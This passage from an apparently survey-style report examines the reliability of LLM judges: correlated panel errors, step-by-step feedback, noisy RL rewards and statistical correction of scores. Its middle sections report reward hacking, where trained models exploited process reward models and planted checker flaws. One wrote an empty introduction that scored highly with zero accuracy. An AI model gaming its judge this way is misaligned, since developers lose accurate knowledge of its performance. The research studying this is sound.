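At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel of nine judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes was right on about 94%. On the SNLI pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. But a user would need human labels to find out which member is best.

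Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, but the best stable method recovered only 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

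Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which people disagree, and judges that all apply a stricter standard than the annotators will disagree with the majority on the same pairs. But disputed labels do not fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

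The judges' verdicts were still more reliable when all nine agreed. They agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Requiring unanimity can also reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections, as it did in Grayzel's test on olympiad proofs. But independent judges would almost never all be wrong together, and these nine were wrong in about one of every eleven unanimous verdicts.

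### Correcting a chain as it is written

A judge can also check each step before the model writes the next one. A false acceptance leaves the chain as it would have been without a judge, but a false rejection may lead the model to replace a correct step with a wrong one. False rejections are therefore the main way step feedback can lower accuracy, and longer chains have more steps where they can occur.

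*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested feedback on each reasoning step in multi-hop questions. The model writes one step at a time, and each step must state a single relation between two named things. A separate judge, fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, compares the step with ten supplied passages and the earlier steps. If it finds an error, it returns the type of error, an explanation and advice on how to fix it. The model can retry up to three times. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 questions from three collections.

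| Model writing the steps | No checking | Checks its own steps | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

Four of the five models did worse when they checked their own steps. They must have revised some chains that would have reached the right answer. Missed errors can't explain the drop, since even a judge that accepted every step would leave the result unchanged.

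The separate judge helped all five models, but partly because its feedback included advice on what to write. When Kwon and colleagues removed the advice and kept only the explanation of the error, three of the models kept half to two-thirds of their gain over no checking. With the advice alone, these three kept nearly all of it. The judge had also been trained on questions from the same three collections. All five models started between 67% and 81% and finished between 84% and 86%, which suggests that the judge's own ability largely determined their final scores.

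Stronger models gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. Each result comes from only 300 questions, so these gains are nine and ten more correct answers, respectively.

### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a judge's errors are random, a correct answer earns a reward with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. The average advantage of a correct answer is the difference:

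J = a − b

For the MATH-500 judge, J = 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502, so a correct answer has about half the advantage it would have with a perfect judge.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues present a theory of how such noise affects learning. As Gupta and Joshi summarize it, the model learns more slowly when J is positive, stops learning when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. At J = 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

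*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power can make up for noisy rewards. It added errors of both kinds to the rewards of two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted when the models sampled many more answers per question, which suggests that noise does more than slow learning.

False rejections matter too, because they remove the reward for good answers. *TinyV* studied a rule-based checker that often failed to recognize correct answers in an unexpected form. The paper's abstract reports this problem in over 38% of model-generated responses, but Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The false rejection rate among all correct responses could therefore be very different. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject,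 which raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

Step scores can fail much more severely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With a reward model from Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With one from Qwen, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics.

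The Qwen judge was arguably right about that sentence. It scores a solution by its worst step, and a text that makes no claims contains no wrong step. Because the judge measured correctness but not usefulness, an empty introduction could score as high as a correct solution.

To find out what the Skywork judge had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after training and rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

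The model was too weak to solve most of these problems, so it had few correct answers to learn from. But a similar failure has occurred on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which training against a process reward model lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 71.1% to 31.2%.

### Why errors multiply under optimization

A benchmark measures a judge's errors on a fixed set of text. Using the judge to filter answers or train a model changes which text matters, because both uses favour whatever the judge scores highly, including text it wrongly accepts.

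Suppose that one answer in 100 is wrong but has a feature that makes the judge score it higher than any correct answer. On randomly chosen answers, this flaw affects only 1% of verdicts. But a program that takes the highest-scoring of 100 answers will choose a wrong one whenever at least one answer has the feature, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Filters that use relative scores, such as the vote Sanyal and colleagues took among the five highest-scoring chains, are also exposed to this error.

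Training also makes the flawed answers more common, because each time the judge rewards the feature, the model becomes more likely to produce it. The false acceptance rate on the model's own output can then rise from 1% towards 100% without any change in the judge.

Tiwari and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. Rewording existing solutions lowered a larger Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02 on average, which on its own would suggest that style hardly affects such judges' scores. But a model trained with a smaller Skywork judge learned wording that the judge overrated, and the same kind of rewording lowered that judge's scores by 0.169.

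Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested the mechanism by planting flaws in a sound checker for arithmetic tasks. The trained model scored 85.6% with the sound checker, but only 0.6% with one planted flaw and 64.3% with another. A third flaw, which caused a false acceptance only half the time, had no such effect because the model did not learn to exploit it. Whether a model can find and repeat an error therefore matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

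People can also deliberately induce judges to accept bad answers.

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that rule-based checkers often reject correct mathematical answers written in a different format. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's training runs, a fine-tuned judge's rewards began to diverge from true accuracy at around step 450. The rule-based checker did not cause this divergence, although it limited how much the model learned. A checker that makes more errors on a fixed test can therefore be safer to train against.

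### When noisy judges still help

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. This fits the theory, because J was positive at 0.2. The errors were also random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

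The result does not hold for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong. Gains by Qwen models on MATH-500 are also weak evidence that a reward works. In another study in the survey, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on this benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

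Judges with natural errors need to be fairly accurate to improve the model being trained. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds may differ in other experiments.

A weak judge can also help if its verdict is not final. One method in the survey trains a model on the majority answer among its own samples and uses a second checker to weight the votes. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker approved were correct, yet the weighted vote beat a plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and test. Results got worse when the researchers discarded every answer the checker rejected. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model only for questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. This avoided the collapse they saw when the reward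 model's scores were the main reward.

Developers can also retrain a judge on its known weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which retraining prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. A new search still found answers that the retrained judge wrongly accepted.

### Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

The correction applied earlier to counts of flagged steps also works for accepted answers. It needs the judge's two error rates, so people must label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sample for judges that grade AI agents' investment-banking work. Two bankers independently decided whether the work met each of 2,464 criteria. They agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements.

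The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so plain accuracy would overstate the reliability of a judge that nearly always answered "met". All the criteria come from 24 tasks, and a judge that misreads one spreadsheet may get many criteria wrong, so the sample contains less information than 2,464 unrelated items would.

Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The judge accepts 84 of the correct ones and 34 of the wrong ones, about the same rates as on MATH-500. It then accepts 5,000 of 10,000 new answers. If *c* is the true share of correct answers and *s* the share accepted, the correction is:

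c = (s − b) / (a − b) = (0.50 − 0.34) / (0.84 − 0.34) = 0.32

So about 32% of the new answers are correct, although the judge accepted 50%.

This estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, because 200 labels measure the two rates only roughly and dividing by 0.50 doubles any error. Running the judge on more answers would hardly reduce the margin, but labelling four times as many answers would halve it. With a judge this inaccurate, it would be better to label a random 200 of the new answers and count the correct ones, which gives a margin of about 6.5 points. The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate or when the same error rates apply to many batches. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

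The developer must also measure the error rates on the kind of text the judge will check. Suppose the developer switches to a stronger model and the judge accepts 83% of its wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. If 60% of the new answers are correct, the judge accepts 83.6% of all the new answers. The old error rates then give an estimate of (0.836 − 0.34) / 0.50, or 99% correct. A model's output changes throughout training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on that output at the start and end of training.

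*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies the same idea to the rewards. It estimates how often the judge reverses a reward and adjusts the training signal to compensate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, with error rates estimated from a labelled sample. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. That assumption fails if a model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, and nobody has tested the method in that case.
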